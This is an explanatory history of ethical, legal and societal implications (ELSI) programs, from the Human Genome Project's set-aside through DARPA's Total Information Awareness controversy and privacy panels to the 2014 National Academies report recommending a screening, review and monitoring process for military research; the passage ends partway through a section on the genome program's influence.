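# The Origins of DARPA's Ethical, Legal and Societal Implications (ELSI) Practice

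## The Human Genome Project's ELSI program and how it worked

ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social (or societal) implications of scientific research, though some institutions write "issues" or "aspects" instead of "implications." *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014), a DARPA-funded study by the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering, uses "ethical" for matters of principle (what people regard as right) and "societal" for matters of interest (what they regard as desirable). Law overlaps with both but often cannot settle them, because concerns about a new technology tend to arise before any statute covers it.

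DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the part of the US Department of Defense that funds high-risk research on new military technology. It has no laboratories of its own. A program manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for a few years, designs a research program, invites proposals, chooses the teams and directs their work. DARPA calls these teams, which come from universities, companies and outside laboratories, "performers." The term ELSI began in civilian biology, with the budget of the Human Genome Project, before DARPA used it.

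### From a press conference to a statute

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was the international effort to map and sequence human DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy led it in the United States, and planners expected it to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. They also expected tests for inherited disease to arrive well before treatments, so people would learn of risks they could do little about, and employers or insurers might learn of them too. In *The Human Genome Project*, Cook-Deegan (1991) listed public fear of how others might handle genetic information as one of the things that could break the political consensus behind the project.

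Two 1988 feasibility studies, one from the National Research Council and one from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had already listed such concerns. But nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for work on them, according to *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst, 1996), an account by the philosopher who ran the NIH program from 1990 to 1994. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, made that commitment on October 1, 1988, at the press conference announcing his appointment as head of the NIH genome office. Answering a reporter's question, he promised 3 to 5 percent of the budget for studies of the ethical, legal and social implications of human genetics. Juengst writes that the appropriations subcommittee that funds NIH was as surprised and skeptical as the biologists were, although many people later assumed that Congress had imposed the idea.

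The administrative steps came over the next two years, and *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) gives the fullest account of them. A working group on ethics was formed in January 1989 to coordinate the two agencies. In March, the NIH genome office published its first call for grant applications, asking scholars what concerns the research raised for society and individuals, which ethical and legal questions needed attention, what could be learned from precedents, what the policy alternatives were, and how to inform and involve the public. The working group held its first formal meeting that September and wrote a mission statement. NIH then set up an ELSI branch inside its new National Center for Human Genome Research, and the Department of Energy started its own program.

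The department needed pressure to fund ethics. At a Senate hearing in 1989, Al Gore, then a senator, learned that it had reserved no money for ethics and told an official that he wanted a commitment comparable to NIH's. Watson warned the department that Congress "will chop your head off" if it did not fund ethics directly (Hanna 1995, *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*).

In November 1990 the two agencies announced a Joint Working Group on Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues, with the clinical psychologist Nancy Wexler as its first chair. In June 1993 Congress wrote the NIH side of the arrangement into law through the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act, which required the genome center to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on the project's ethical and legal issues, including patents. Watson had made his promise almost five years earlier, and NIH was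 already spending about that share.

The usual founding date of 1990 refers to the start of the formal ELSI programs at the two agencies. NHGRI's *1990* records this event in the historical timeline of the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the name of the NIH genome center since 1997. Watson's promise and the first call for applications came earlier, and the statute came later. The date is slightly early for the Department of Energy, which spent nothing on ELSI until fiscal 1991. Official accounts differ on whether the working group began in 1989 or 1990, probably because its members started as temporary advisers and, according to Juengst, became a standing body with its own mission only in the fall of 1990.

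### The money, the grants and the working group

Watson's set-aside gave ELSI a percentage of the genome budget, so ELSI spending grew with the project. At NIH the share was 3 percent in fiscal 1990, 4.7 percent in 1991 and an average of 5.1 percent from 1992 to 1995, according to NHGRI's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*. The Department of Energy stayed at 3 percent.

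By the end of fiscal 1999, NIH had spent more than $58 million on over 190 ELSI research and education projects, and the Department of Energy had spent about $18.2 million on more than 95, according to NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000). The department's yearly figures in the same review add up to $18.5 million. The reviewers wrote that no granting agency had ever before acknowledged the implications of a science through a formal budget set-aside.

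Most of the money went to scholars outside the government, through the same competition that NIH runs for laboratory science. Lawyers, philosophers, sociologists and others proposed their own research questions. NIH staff sent each proposal to a panel that might include bioethicists, geneticists, theologians and genetic counselors, and the genome center's advisory council then reviewed it. Applications rose from just over 20 in the first year to about 75 a year, and between a fifth and a quarter of them won funding. NIH had no permanent panel for ELSI proposals. It justified this by the variety of the applications, but Hanna objected that it left nobody with an overall view of their quality.

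The project's first five-year plan committed the ELSI program to understanding the implications of genome research and to developing "initial policy options," and the working group took on much of the policy work. In 1990 outside consultants, including the group's founding members, picked four priorities: the use of new tests in clinics, privacy, discrimination, and education. The group then set up task forces. One, on insurance, recommended in 1993 that insurers not use genetic information to deny or limit coverage. Members also raised concerns about employment with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which issued guidance in March 1995 that the Americans with Disabilities Act covers discrimination based on genetic information.

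ELSI grants could also influence clinical practice, though this took years and coordination. In 1991 NIH asked for studies of carrier screening for cystic fibrosis, funded seven, and brought the investigators together in a consortium. Their results were the basis for a 1997 NIH consensus conference, and two professional colleges drew on its recommendations for their practice guidelines. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Boyer and McEwen call this the first direct use of ELSI research in clinical policy. Both were directors of the program from the 1990s on.

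### Criticisms and replies

Some of the scientists thought the ELSI program was a waste of research money or, worse, would draw attention to potential trouble. At a briefing in 1990, one senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to "put the cat on TV." Juengst concedes that genetic tests raise few problems that are new to medicine. But he argues that compulsory sterilization and the sickle-cell screening programs of the 1970s had already shown how badly well-meant uses of genetics could go, and that the public would see new tests in light of that history whatever NIH did.

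Critics of the genome project suspected that the ELSI money was there to keep them quiet, and some remarks attributed to Watson are consistent with that. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Singer, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) quotes him from a 1996 article in *Science* as saying of the program, "It kept us from being attacked." Dolan and colleagues repeat a harsher account from the law professor Lori Andrews, who chaired the working group in 1995 and 1996. She reported that Watson had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done." But people who had worked closely with him told Hanna that he truly believed the studies were needed. These are all recollections, some of them second-hand, and they are weak evidence of what he intended in 1988. His motive also matters less than whether the program's design left grantees free to criticize the project that funded them.

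On that point Juengst has a fairly good case, though he is defending a program he ran. Grantees chose their own topics, and peer review kept officials at a distance from their conclusions. Stephen Hilgartner used his grant to study how the genome project set its priorities, including those of the ELSI program. Dorothy Nelkin analyzed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. When NIH canceled a conference grant that had passed peer review, a national controversy followed and the grant was reinstated. But Juengst admits that the program took the value of genome research for granted, so it would not fund research on whether the public money should have gone elsewhere. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, decided not to apply for funds, to protect its independence.

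A more practical complaint was that the studies did not affect policy. Hanna argued that the program had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to people who did. Grantees published in academic journals that few policymakers read, and only people trained to write grant applications had a say in the agenda. A House committee reached a similar view in 1992 and recommended an independent advisory commission. Juengst replied that a community of funded experts could work as an "un-commission," able to inform many decisions without issuing official positions, and that turning the program into an ordinary commission would remove the protections of the grant system. The record up to 1995 partly supports both arguments. The employment guidance shows that the program could influence policy, but it came about largely because working group members and staff talked to the regulator,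 which is the kind of route that Hanna said the grants lacked.

The working group's autonomy came into dispute in 1996. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson in 1993, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Andrews resigned as chair in February, complaining that the genome center interfered with the group's budget and position statements. She later said that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without consulting it. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy was limited because "it is not a free-standing commission." Troy Duster, the sociologist who stood in for Andrews, wanted the group to be autonomous. He also asked why sequencing should get 95 percent of the money and work on social consequences 5 percent, and suggested an even split.

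In April Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy, Ari Patrinos, appointed a committee to evaluate the group. The committee delivered its findings in December in NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*. It concluded that the group's responsibilities were "much too broad to be satisfied by any single body." Members had worked on national policy questions and given less advice on the research grants than they might have. They had also worked inside two agencies whose genome offices existed to map and sequence DNA. The committee noted serious concerns about the group's lack of resources and independence, and about NIH staff failing to share essential information with it.

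The committee's solution was to have a small expert committee oversee the grants, NIH coordinate ethics activities across its institutes, and a chartered advisory committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services take over policy. The members thought the Secretary's office offered as much independence as a body inside government could have, but acknowledged that a totally independent critique of federal research might be impossible from within the federal government. The rest of the working group resigned, and its work had ended by 1997.

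Accounts still differ on whether the evaluation was meant to end the group. Boyer and McEwen describe it as part of routine five-year planning. Dolan and colleagues connect it with Andrews's resignation and suggest either that Collins got rid of a group with an inconvenient agenda or that policy work moved to better-placed committees, such as one on genetic testing that the Secretary chartered in 1998. The evaluation began two months after Andrews, the chair, quit in protest, so it is hard to see as purely routine. But the complaint about the program's policy role predated that quarrel, as the 1992 House report shows. The advisory groups that NIH created afterward had the narrower, more internal job of reviewing grants and suggesting research priorities.

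### The term spreads beyond genetics

Other funders copied the model during these arguments. In 1994 the European Union introduced its own label, ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "implications." *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) describes ELSA as partly modeled on the American program. By 2002 Norway's research council was using the European label for work on nanotechnology and neurotechnology as well as biotechnology.

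The most important extension of ELSI in the United States was the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research program launched in 2001 to study and build materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. One of its goals is responsible development, which includes attention to "ethical, legal, and societal implications." These include how applications enter society, how open the decisions about them are, and how well policy responds to the people affected. Agencies in the initiative funded centers at the University of California, Santa Barbara and Arizona State University to study such questions, and built ELSI components into their new research programs.

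Singer and colleagues credit the genome program with setting the standard that the nanotechnology initiative followed. The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering committee later listed both among the precedents it gave DARPA. DARPA came to use the phrase "societal implications," as the nanotechnology initiative had. The shared wording suggests, but does not prove, that the agency took the phrase from the initiative.

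## Cancelled programs, privacy rules and DARPA's first ELSI panels, 2002 to 2013

DARPA took up ELSI after one of its own programs failed politically. In August 2010, it committed to this kind of analysis on privacy issues, citing the history of Total Information Awareness (TIA), a counterterrorism program that Congress had shut down in 2003. The office that ran TIA had also sponsored the Policy Analysis Market, which collapsed that summer within days of drawing public attention.

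### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office to bring together its counterterrorism software projects. The office opened in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. Its main project was Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA). *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, dates the project's start to fiscal 2003, which began in October 2002. DARPA requested $53.8 million for TIA for fiscal 2004, not counting the 15 other programs that might feed into it.

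TIA's premise was that terrorists have to travel and buy things, and that their transactions form a pattern. According to Nextgov's *DARPA trying to soothe TIA fears* (2003), analysts would imagine an attack, work out what people preparing it would have to do, and search databases for that pattern. The data might include visa applications, driver's licenses, car rentals, and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals. The model case was the September 11 hijackers. Some had taken flying lessons but showed interest in level flight and not in takeoff or landing, and had bought one-way tickets late and with cash. No single act was illegal, but software might have connected them. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that TIA would first look for suspicious patterns in the mass of transactions and then identify individuals.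 Ordinary investigators would take over from there.

Critics objected to this order of work because it meant searching the records of people who were not suspected of anything. The government would need access to databases, most of them held by private companies, that might cover the daily lives of most Americans. On January 14, 2003, a coalition of organizations sent a letter asking the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee to stop TIA, which it said was "opening the door to a massive domestic surveillance system." The Center for Democracy and Technology published the letter (CDT, 2003).

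DARPA's defense was that it built tools and did not use them. The agency's director told a House subcommittee in May 2003 that its people were essentially "tool makers" (Tether, 2003). According to the security news site OODA Loop, he also said that "we are not developing a system to profile the American public" and that TIA would rely mostly on information the government already held. DARPA ran the experiments with the Army's intelligence command, using lawfully collected intelligence and artificial data. But the critics were responding to what Poindexter, the program's head, had said about its purpose. He had told a conference in August 2002 that the "transaction space" was a significant new source of data that needed to be mined.

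DARPA also paid for research on protecting privacy. One project, at the research center PARC, was a "privacy appliance," a device that would sit between the analyst and a private database, under the control of someone independent of the government. It had three functions:

- It would block combinations of queries that could reveal the identity of ordinary citizens.
- It would release identifying details only to authorized users.
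- It would keep a permanent record of who had looked at what.

The National Research Council thought this left hard problems unsolved. Answers from separate databases may be safe on their own but expose people once somebody merges them, and no technique for hiding identities helps if an authorized user can ask for the full linked file.

In February 2003, Congress passed a law that required a report on TIA within 90 days and barred the Pentagon from deploying the program without congressional approval. DARPA delivered the report on May 20 and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness that month to ease public concern. A second law, enacted on September 30, ended funding for most of the program and required DARPA to close Poindexter's office. It allowed four projects, three of them originally part of TIA, to continue for foreign intelligence.

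The auditors published their findings that December. They criticized DARPA for not assessing the effects on privacy while it was designing TIA, and for leaving the Pentagon's experts on policy, privacy and law out of the experiments, but they did not conclude that TIA had violated anyone's privacy. None of the three main development contracts required any work on privacy. DARPA replied that the law did not require a privacy assessment for intelligence systems and that it was not building a system for domestic law enforcement. The auditors agreed about the law but thought an assessment prudent anyway, since senior Pentagon officials had said publicly that TIA might go to law enforcement agencies. DARPA held that it was not responsible for privacy in later use. The auditors had the better argument, because choices made during development would affect what a police force or intelligence agency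 could do with the finished system.

Closing the program may have made privacy harder to protect. A 2006 *National Journal* article, cited by the National Research Council, used documents and intelligence sources to report that much of the research had moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, often under the same contracts but with new project names. The work on the privacy appliance lost its funding. The legal scholar K. A. Taipale called the defunding a likely "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties, because similar projects continued where outsiders could not easily review them.

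### The Policy Analysis Market

The Policy Analysis Market was meant to forecast political events, particularly in the Middle East. In such a futures market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out only if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group put the chance of the event at roughly 30 percent. People with relevant knowledge can profit by trading on it, so the price can combine knowledge that no single analyst has. InternetNews' *Terrorist Futures Site Sinks Poindexter* describes the market as the first phase of FutureMap, a larger project that DARPA had originally considered a possible component of TIA.

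The market caused trouble because of the events people could trade on. The Washington Times (2003) reported that it was designed to anticipate terrorist attacks, assassinations and wars. *A Bad Bet on a Futures Market* (Lewis, 2003), a column for *Fortune*, added North Korean missile launches and described a scheme in which players could profit by predicting such events correctly. People found it distasteful to make money from killings, and also worried that a trader might help bring about the attack he had bet on. In 2014, the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering committee acknowledged that the incentive to do so may have been very small, and considered the forecasting method arguably promising, with some support in the scientific literature.

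None of this helped once the plan became news in the last week of July 2003. The Senate moved to block the project, and the Pentagon had shut it down by July 30, according to a headline listed in *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*. Newspapers reported on July 31 that Poindexter would resign.

In his resignation letter of August 12, Poindexter defended both projects and blamed ignorance, distortion and Washington's "highly-charged political environment" (OODA Loop, 2003). He also regretted failing to reassure the public that "we do not intend to spy on them" (CBS News, *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap*). He had a point about distortion, since the TIA experiments had not used Americans' private records, but this was a poor answer to people worried about what the finished system would do.

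The two programs failed in different ways. TIA included privacy research, and it gained two oversight boards in February 2003, but only after Congress and the public had started asking questions. Anyone could understand the ethical objection to the market from a headline, and a technical defense of the method could not resolve it. The committee later cited the market as an example of how neglecting ethical and societal issues can end scientifically sound research.

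### The advice DARPA already had

Two groups of reviewers had suggested remedies well before 2010. In 2003 the Pentagon's auditors recommended that the under secretary responsible for acquisition and technology, who oversaw DARPA, appoint a "Privacy Ombudsman" to scrutinize technology like TIA. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had created the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee in February 2003 in response to the TIA controversy. In May 2004 the committee proposed a senior privacy officer for the Defense Department and more research on data mining, including its "legal, ethical, social and practical issues," in the words of Nextgov's *Group issues privacy tips* (2004).

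John Marsh, a committee member and former secretary of the Army, explained the committee's reasoning to Congress that August. His testimony is in the House Judiciary Committee's *Privacy and Civil Liberties in the Hands of the Government Post-September 11* (2005). Marsh's committee wanted outside privacy advisers and regular audits, but he said its strongest and most controversial proposals were for accountability outside the agency. A court would have to approve searches of personal information about Americans, and agency heads would have to brief Congress at least once a year. Marsh suspected that the lack of such checks had contributed to public unrest over TIA. He also regretted that Congress had stopped DARPA's privacy research along with the program.

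DARPA's 2010 measures included an ombudsman and outside advisers but nothing like the court approval, partly because the committee had designed that check for agencies that search real people's records, which DARPA mostly did not do. The two sets of measures closely resemble each other, but this does not prove that DARPA worked from the earlier reports. The agency also had a more recent prompt in President Obama's May 2010 National Security Strategy, and it presented its new rules as consistent with that strategy.

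### The privacy principles of August 2010

DARPA unveiled its privacy principles on August 9, 2010, according to *DARPA draws White House praise, will appoint privacy ombudsman* (2010), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The agency acknowledged that TIA had been at "the leading edge of the tension" between new security technology and individual privacy. It said that if its research went well, "we will necessarily bump up against these concerns."

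DARPA had three privacy principles. It would consistently examine how its research affected privacy. It would analyze the privacy dimension of ongoing projects "with respect to their ethical, legal and societal implications," as a White House science official put it in the post *DARPA Develops New Privacy Principles* (Kalil, 2010). It would respond openly to what it found in unclassified work, while classified work would get an independent review.

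The second principle contains the ELSI phrase, but it committed DARPA to consider the ethical, legal and societal side of privacy questions only. A drug that keeps soldiers awake or a new type of weapon could raise serious ethical questions and still fall outside it. August 2010 is therefore a sound date for DARPA's public use of the phrase and for a policy on privacy, but not for a general ELSI policy.

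As one of four measures that came with the principles, DARPA assigned an internal privacy ombudsman to work with the Defense Department's Privacy Office. DARPA described the role only as a liaison, although the title suggests someone who hears complaints from outside. It had released no other details, according to Ombuds Blog's *DARPA to Create Ombuds for Privacy Issues* (2010). The auditors had wanted the under secretary to appoint such an official, but DARPA's ombudsman worked inside the agency whose programs raised the privacy questions.

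The second measure was an independent Privacy Review Panel of scholars and experts in policy and technology. It was to assess privacy laws, regulations, technologies and norms, and to advise individual program managers early in their programs. In February 2011 the panel met DARPA to discuss how privacy law and policy affected the agency's programs and "to help DARPA create an internal privacy accountability process," according to the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering. The wording implies that DARPA was still working out how to hold its managers to its privacy principles six months after publishing them.

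DARPA also formed a working group with the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. This was the only one of the four measures with ELSI in its name. The group dealt with personally identifiable information in research, including the special problems of protecting military operations and intelligence sources. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA sets privacy rules for its programs*, DARPA called the group an extension of the institutional review board model of shared responsibility. Institutional review boards are committees that must approve federally funded research on human subjects before it can start. The comparison is generous because DARPA's description did not give the working group this power.

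Route Fifty reported that DARPA asked the National Academy of Sciences to study what new technology could mean for ethics and society as it changes quickly and becomes available to more people. The request went well beyond privacy and led to the 2014 report.

### Advice on synthetic biology: the Living Foundries committee

DARPA next used the privacy panel as a model in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to do useful things such as making chemicals. It gave its synthetic biology program, Living Foundries, an advisory committee on ethical and societal issues. According to the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering, the committee had duties throughout the life of a project.

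The committee helped shape DARPA's calls for proposals, so it could raise concerns while the research goals were still open. It then reviewed every proposal and flagged possible problems. Once the research began, the committee monitored it for issues that nobody had foreseen. When results arrived, it considered how DARPA should release and publicize them, and what others might do with them. For a proposal to make a microbe produce a new compound, the committee could ask at the start whether the compound was dangerous, during the work whether the microbe had turned out to have other uses, and at the end whether publishing the method would help someone misuse it.

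The genome project's set-aside mostly paid scholars to write their own studies. The Living Foundries advisers had no such research budget, but they saw the technical plans early enough to influence them. According to the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering committee, advisers who work inside a research program get detailed technical knowledge, but they often lack the money and freedom to set their own agenda, and the program may co-opt them.

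The committee held a day-long meeting in 2012 to introduce DARPA's program officials to the ethical, legal and societal issues in synthetic biology. At the time of the 2014 report, it was still planning to meet program managers one-on-one and join performers at retreats. The report explains how DARPA designed the committee but not how well it worked, and gives no case in which the committee changed a proposal or delayed a publication.

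Advisers sent their advice to the director through the program manager. This was efficient because the manager could fix most problems directly, but it was poorly suited to serious disagreements, since a manager who wanted to press ahead would be the one reporting the objection. The advisers had some ways around the manager. They gave feedback directly to performers, and DARPA encouraged them to discuss their work with anyone they chose, inside or outside the agency. An adviser whose warning had no effect could therefore take it elsewhere, at least when the work was not classified.

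DARPA set no procedure for handling problems the committee found, because it expected cases to vary too much for a single process. That is a reasonable argument for flexibility in choosing a remedy, since a risky publication and a risky experiment need different responses, but it is a less convincing reason to leave open who must reply to a warning, or by when.

### What the panels could compel

None of these bodies had a documented power to stop a program, withhold money or make a manager respond to its concerns. The privacy panel and the Living Foundries committee gave advice, and DARPA decided what to do with it. The principles were DARPA's own policy, which it could change without outside approval.

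The program managers' attitude was especially important because of the agency's structure. In *DARPA Testimony 2011*, a statement to a House subcommittee, then director Dugan (2011) counted about 120 program managers handling a budget of nearly $3 billion, with one layer of management between them and the director. An adviser who persuaded a manager could therefore get a program changed quickly, but one who failed had few other people to turn to. Dugan said the managers were "once again running programs in their best judgment" and that, to protect fragile innovative ideas, "you must say 'yes' before 'no.'" The statement came a month after the privacy panel's meeting and mentions neither the panel nor the principles, though a budget statement may not be where they would appear.

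Binding limits on DARPA's work came from outside the new panels. Review boards could block studies on human subjects, and Congress could cut off funding, as it had done with TIA. The Pentagon's legal reviews of new weapons begin when the military acquires a weapon, so they do not cover research and development. For most early-stage projects, the panels added a chance to notice problems in time to address them, but DARPA decided whether to do so.

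DARPA's website carried the principles on September 1, 2013, but the agency had taken the page down by the time the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering published their report in 2014, and the committee had to cite an archived copy. Agencies reorganize their websites for many reasons, so the removal does not show that DARPA had abandoned the policy. But outsiders could no longer easily hold the agency to its promises, including its promise to respond openly.

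## The 2014 National Academies report and the process it recommended

The study DARPA requested in 2010 ended with a recommended procedure for checking every research project an agency funds. DARPA paid for the study, under award HR0011-11-C-0038, but was not obliged to follow the advice. The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering committee traced the request partly to the privacy disputes of the previous decade, which had persuaded DARPA that it needed a more systematic approach to ELSI.

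### The committee and its subject

William Ballhaus, retired from the Aerospace Corporation, and Jean-Lou Chameau of the California Institute of Technology co-chaired the 18-member committee. Its members had expertise in ethics, human rights, national security law, military operations, weapons procurement, risk analysis, biomedicine, information technology and the media. They first met on August 30, 2011, when Norman Whitaker of DARPA discussed the assignment with them, according to the National Academies' *Meeting Agendas and Participants*. They met five more times. The committee had 21 months for the assignment, but the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering released a prepublication version of the report only in December 2013. The finished book came out in March 2014, according to a distributor's catalog.

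DARPA had asked about "democratized" technologies, meaning ones that progress rapidly and have low barriers to entry. The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering committee thought people would easily misunderstand the word, so it wrote "emerging and readily available" (ERA) technologies instead. Nuclear weapons require large engineered systems, but a small state, a criminal group or even one person may be able to adapt software or synthetic biology to new uses. The committee concluded that because so many people can take these technologies in new directions, nobody can predict their uses well and any American lead in them is likely to be brief.

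The committee studied seven examples: information technology, synthetic biology, neuroscience, robotics, prosthetics and human enhancement, cyber weapons, and nonlethal weapons. It left out nanotechnology, which DARPA's assignment had mentioned, because the National Nanotechnology Initiative already had a well-funded ELSI effort. Some expert reviewers of the draft thought the advice applied to nearly all military research. The committee hoped this was true but did not claim it, because it had examined only ERA technologies.

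The committee assumed that defending the country is morally sound and accepted the American policy of seeking technological superiority. It excluded debate over whether military research is ethical at all, and it did not judge any program in DARPA's portfolio.

### Why civilian methods needed changing

Most earlier work on ELSI concerned civilian science, where researchers do not normally intend to hurt anyone, whereas weapons designers often do. The committee therefore replaced the civilian aim of avoiding harm with avoiding unnecessary harm, which raises questions about how much harm, to whom and by what means. New weapons also change what counts as harm. A cyberattack might ruin a country's economy without killing anyone, and living far from a military target would not protect a civilian from it.

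Secrecy is another difference, since fewer people can review classified work. The committee held that classified projects should still be reviewed, because people can often discuss the ethics of a project without mentioning its classified parts, and an agency can consult people who have security clearances but no connection to the project. It conceded, though, that methods designed for open research would probably work less well on classified projects. This limitation is serious, because public criticism forced DARPA to change course over Total Information Awareness.

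Military needs can also be urgent. During the first Gulf War, American commanders found they had no bomb that could destroy deeply buried Iraqi bunkers. Two companies developed one, and the military first used it in combat 17 days after work began. For such cases, the committee suggested studying the ethical issues alongside the engineering and continuing after the weapon enters service. It added that foundational research is seldom this urgent, so urgency is not a good reason to ignore ELSI in early-stage work.

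### The gap in the existing legal review

The Defense Department already had one relevant check, a legal review of the weapons it acquires. The review follows from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed and which obliges countries to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Department lawyers ask whether the normal or expected use of a weapon would comply with the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how countries may fight. They do not have to consider every way someone might misuse it.

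The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering committee objected that this review comes too late and covers too little. Lawyers need a specific weapon to examine, so they do not review research. They consider only whether the military's stated use of the weapon would be legal. The services also define "weapon" differently, and the Air Force's definition excludes electronic warfare devices. As of summer 2013, the committee knew of no written guidance on exactly when during acquisition the review must happen.

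W. Hays Parks, a lawyer who had conducted many of these reviews, thought the system worked well. In his experience, program managers generally knew the laws of war and asked for advice early, sometimes during research, especially where the lawyers had built good relations with them. This weakens the committee's complaint about timing, but such early advice depends on personal contacts and covers only the law. A drug or implant to improve a healthy soldier's memory might raise difficult ethical questions without counting as a weapon.

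### The findings and the first recommendation

The committee made five findings:

- Some ERA technologies will raise complex issues in military settings, and some of these will differ from the civilian ones.
- Policies on science and technology will not last unless decision makers attend to ELSI.
- Public reaction sometimes affects how much support a project gets.
- ELSI concerns are very hard to predict accurately when a technology is new.
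- Any remedy depends on how an agency carries it out in its programs and individual projects.

The difficulty of predicting problems influenced the recommended process most. If nobody can foresee every problem, an agency has to keep checking for them after its initial review.

The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering committee addressed its first four recommendations to "interested agencies," meaning those that wanted to deal with ELSI in their research. It asked these agencies' senior leaders to declare publicly that they cared about ELSI, to repeat the message periodically, and to make someone in the agency accountable for these issues.

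The model for this accountability came from companies whose mistakes can kill people or lose billions of dollars. A quality engineer on a rocket project, for example, works for the project manager but also answers to the company's head of quality, and can report a defect there if the project manager ignores it. Both managers must approve the engineer's assignment, and either can end it, an arrangement known as "two to hire, one to fire." The National Academies committee did not insist on this exact structure, but a second reporting line would have addressed a weakness in DARPA's Living Foundries committee, whose advice reached the director through the manager of the program under review.

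### The five-part process

The second recommendation set out the process, which begins with ELSI screening, a quick check of every proposed project, classified or not. Applicants name the concerns they think their research might raise, and the agency then makes its own judgment. The committee expected that most projects would raise no new concerns and would move on. One employee might do the screening part-time, or a large agency might need a committee, but whoever does it must understand both the technology and the likely ethical concerns.

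Flagged proposals get a closer review, in which reviewers ask how likely each problem is, how serious it would be, and whether anything could reduce it. The agency might then drop the project, slow it down, change it, or go ahead while also paying for research on its effects. The committee left agencies to decide whether this review should come before or after the funding decision, as long as the results could still change the research.

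Monitoring follows, and it covers all projects, including those that passed the first screening. The closer review will probably clear a harmless project that a screener flagged, but only later monitoring can catch a real problem that a screener missed. The committee wanted reviewers to look for new issues without reopening old arguments, and to respond if public opinion of a project changed, even if the project had not.

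The committee also recommended consulting people outside the agency as needed, including technical experts, likely users and researchers. Consultation did not require everyone to agree. One of the committee's arguments for it was that the military can order American troops to use a device they find objectionable but cannot order allied troops to do so.

Finally, the committee recommended that the agency periodically review the process itself, mainly to keep it from burdening researchers and managers. The committee wanted ELSI policies to have a "light footprint" (National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering). It did not ask agencies to measure how many problems their reviewers had missed, which would have been a better test of whether the process worked.

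### An illustration: bacteria that find land mines

The committee published a sample procedure for the screening, review and monitoring steps. As an invented example, suppose a university team asks an agency to fund a soil bacterium that glows near buried explosives, so that soldiers can find land mines.

1. **Application.** A question on the form asks about ethical, legal and societal issues. The team answers that the bacteria might spread beyond the minefield.
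2. **Screening.** An agency employee reads the answer but is not bound by it. She adds that most of the minefields are abroad, in countries that may not want engineered organisms in their soil, and sends the proposal for closer review.
3. **Assessment.** A committee of agency staff first asks whether it has the right expertise. It does not, so it brings in an outside soil ecologist. The members decide that a spread is unlikely but would be hard to reverse. They recommend funding the work if the team keeps the bacteria in a sealed greenhouse. They could also have found the concerns too minor to require action, recommended against funding, or referred the matter to senior officials.
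4. **Annual review.** A year later the team reports that it could adapt the bacteria to detect traces of illegal drugs. Police might then want to use them on private land. The committee recommends a study of the privacy issues before the team develops that version.

If the employee had cleared the proposal at the start, she could have screened it again at the annual review and might have flagged it then because of the new use.

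The assessment committee could only make recommendations, and agency officials would still make the decisions. This made the process weaker than the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs, one of the models that the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering committee considered. That committee noted that an FDA review costs about $1 million, roughly 0.1 percent of what a company invests in an approved drug, which suggests that careful review can be affordable. But companies have to take the FDA's questions seriously because it can keep a drug off the market.

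The committee thought that screening would rarely, if ever, occupy one employee full time, and suspected that the extra work on each project would be small once an agency was used to the process. These were guesses, since no agency had tried the whole procedure. The estimate for screening is plausible, but monitoring every project and assembling experts for the difficult ones would take considerably more work.

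### Training and outside help

In its remaining recommendations, the committee urged agencies to train program managers, who generally had no background in ELSI, and suggested the fate of Total Information Awareness as a case to study. It also urged agencies to record which issues they had faced, how they had responded and what had resulted. Without such records, officials at an agency with high turnover, like DARPA, may repeat a mistake their predecessors made a few years earlier.

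The committee also recommended that agencies build up outside expertise, because some problems require more knowledge than managers can be expected to have. Agencies could hire consultants, appoint an advisory board, bring in experts for a year or two, or fund ELSI research. In its last recommendation, the committee asked universities and other research institutions to help their scientists with ELSI, as they already do with contracts and legal matters. It advised them to use existing procedures, such as review boards for human subjects, where these covered the problem.

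### How much came from the genome program

In January 2012 the committee heard from Jean McEwen, who directed the ELSI program at the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). NHGRI usually gave ELSI grants to independent scholars, but by then it was also trying to fund ELSI work alongside the science. In fiscal 2012 it asked for proposals that combined biological and ELSI research in a single project. In most cases the ELSI part was to be about 20 percent of the award, and a proposal with strong science but poor ELSI research could not win.

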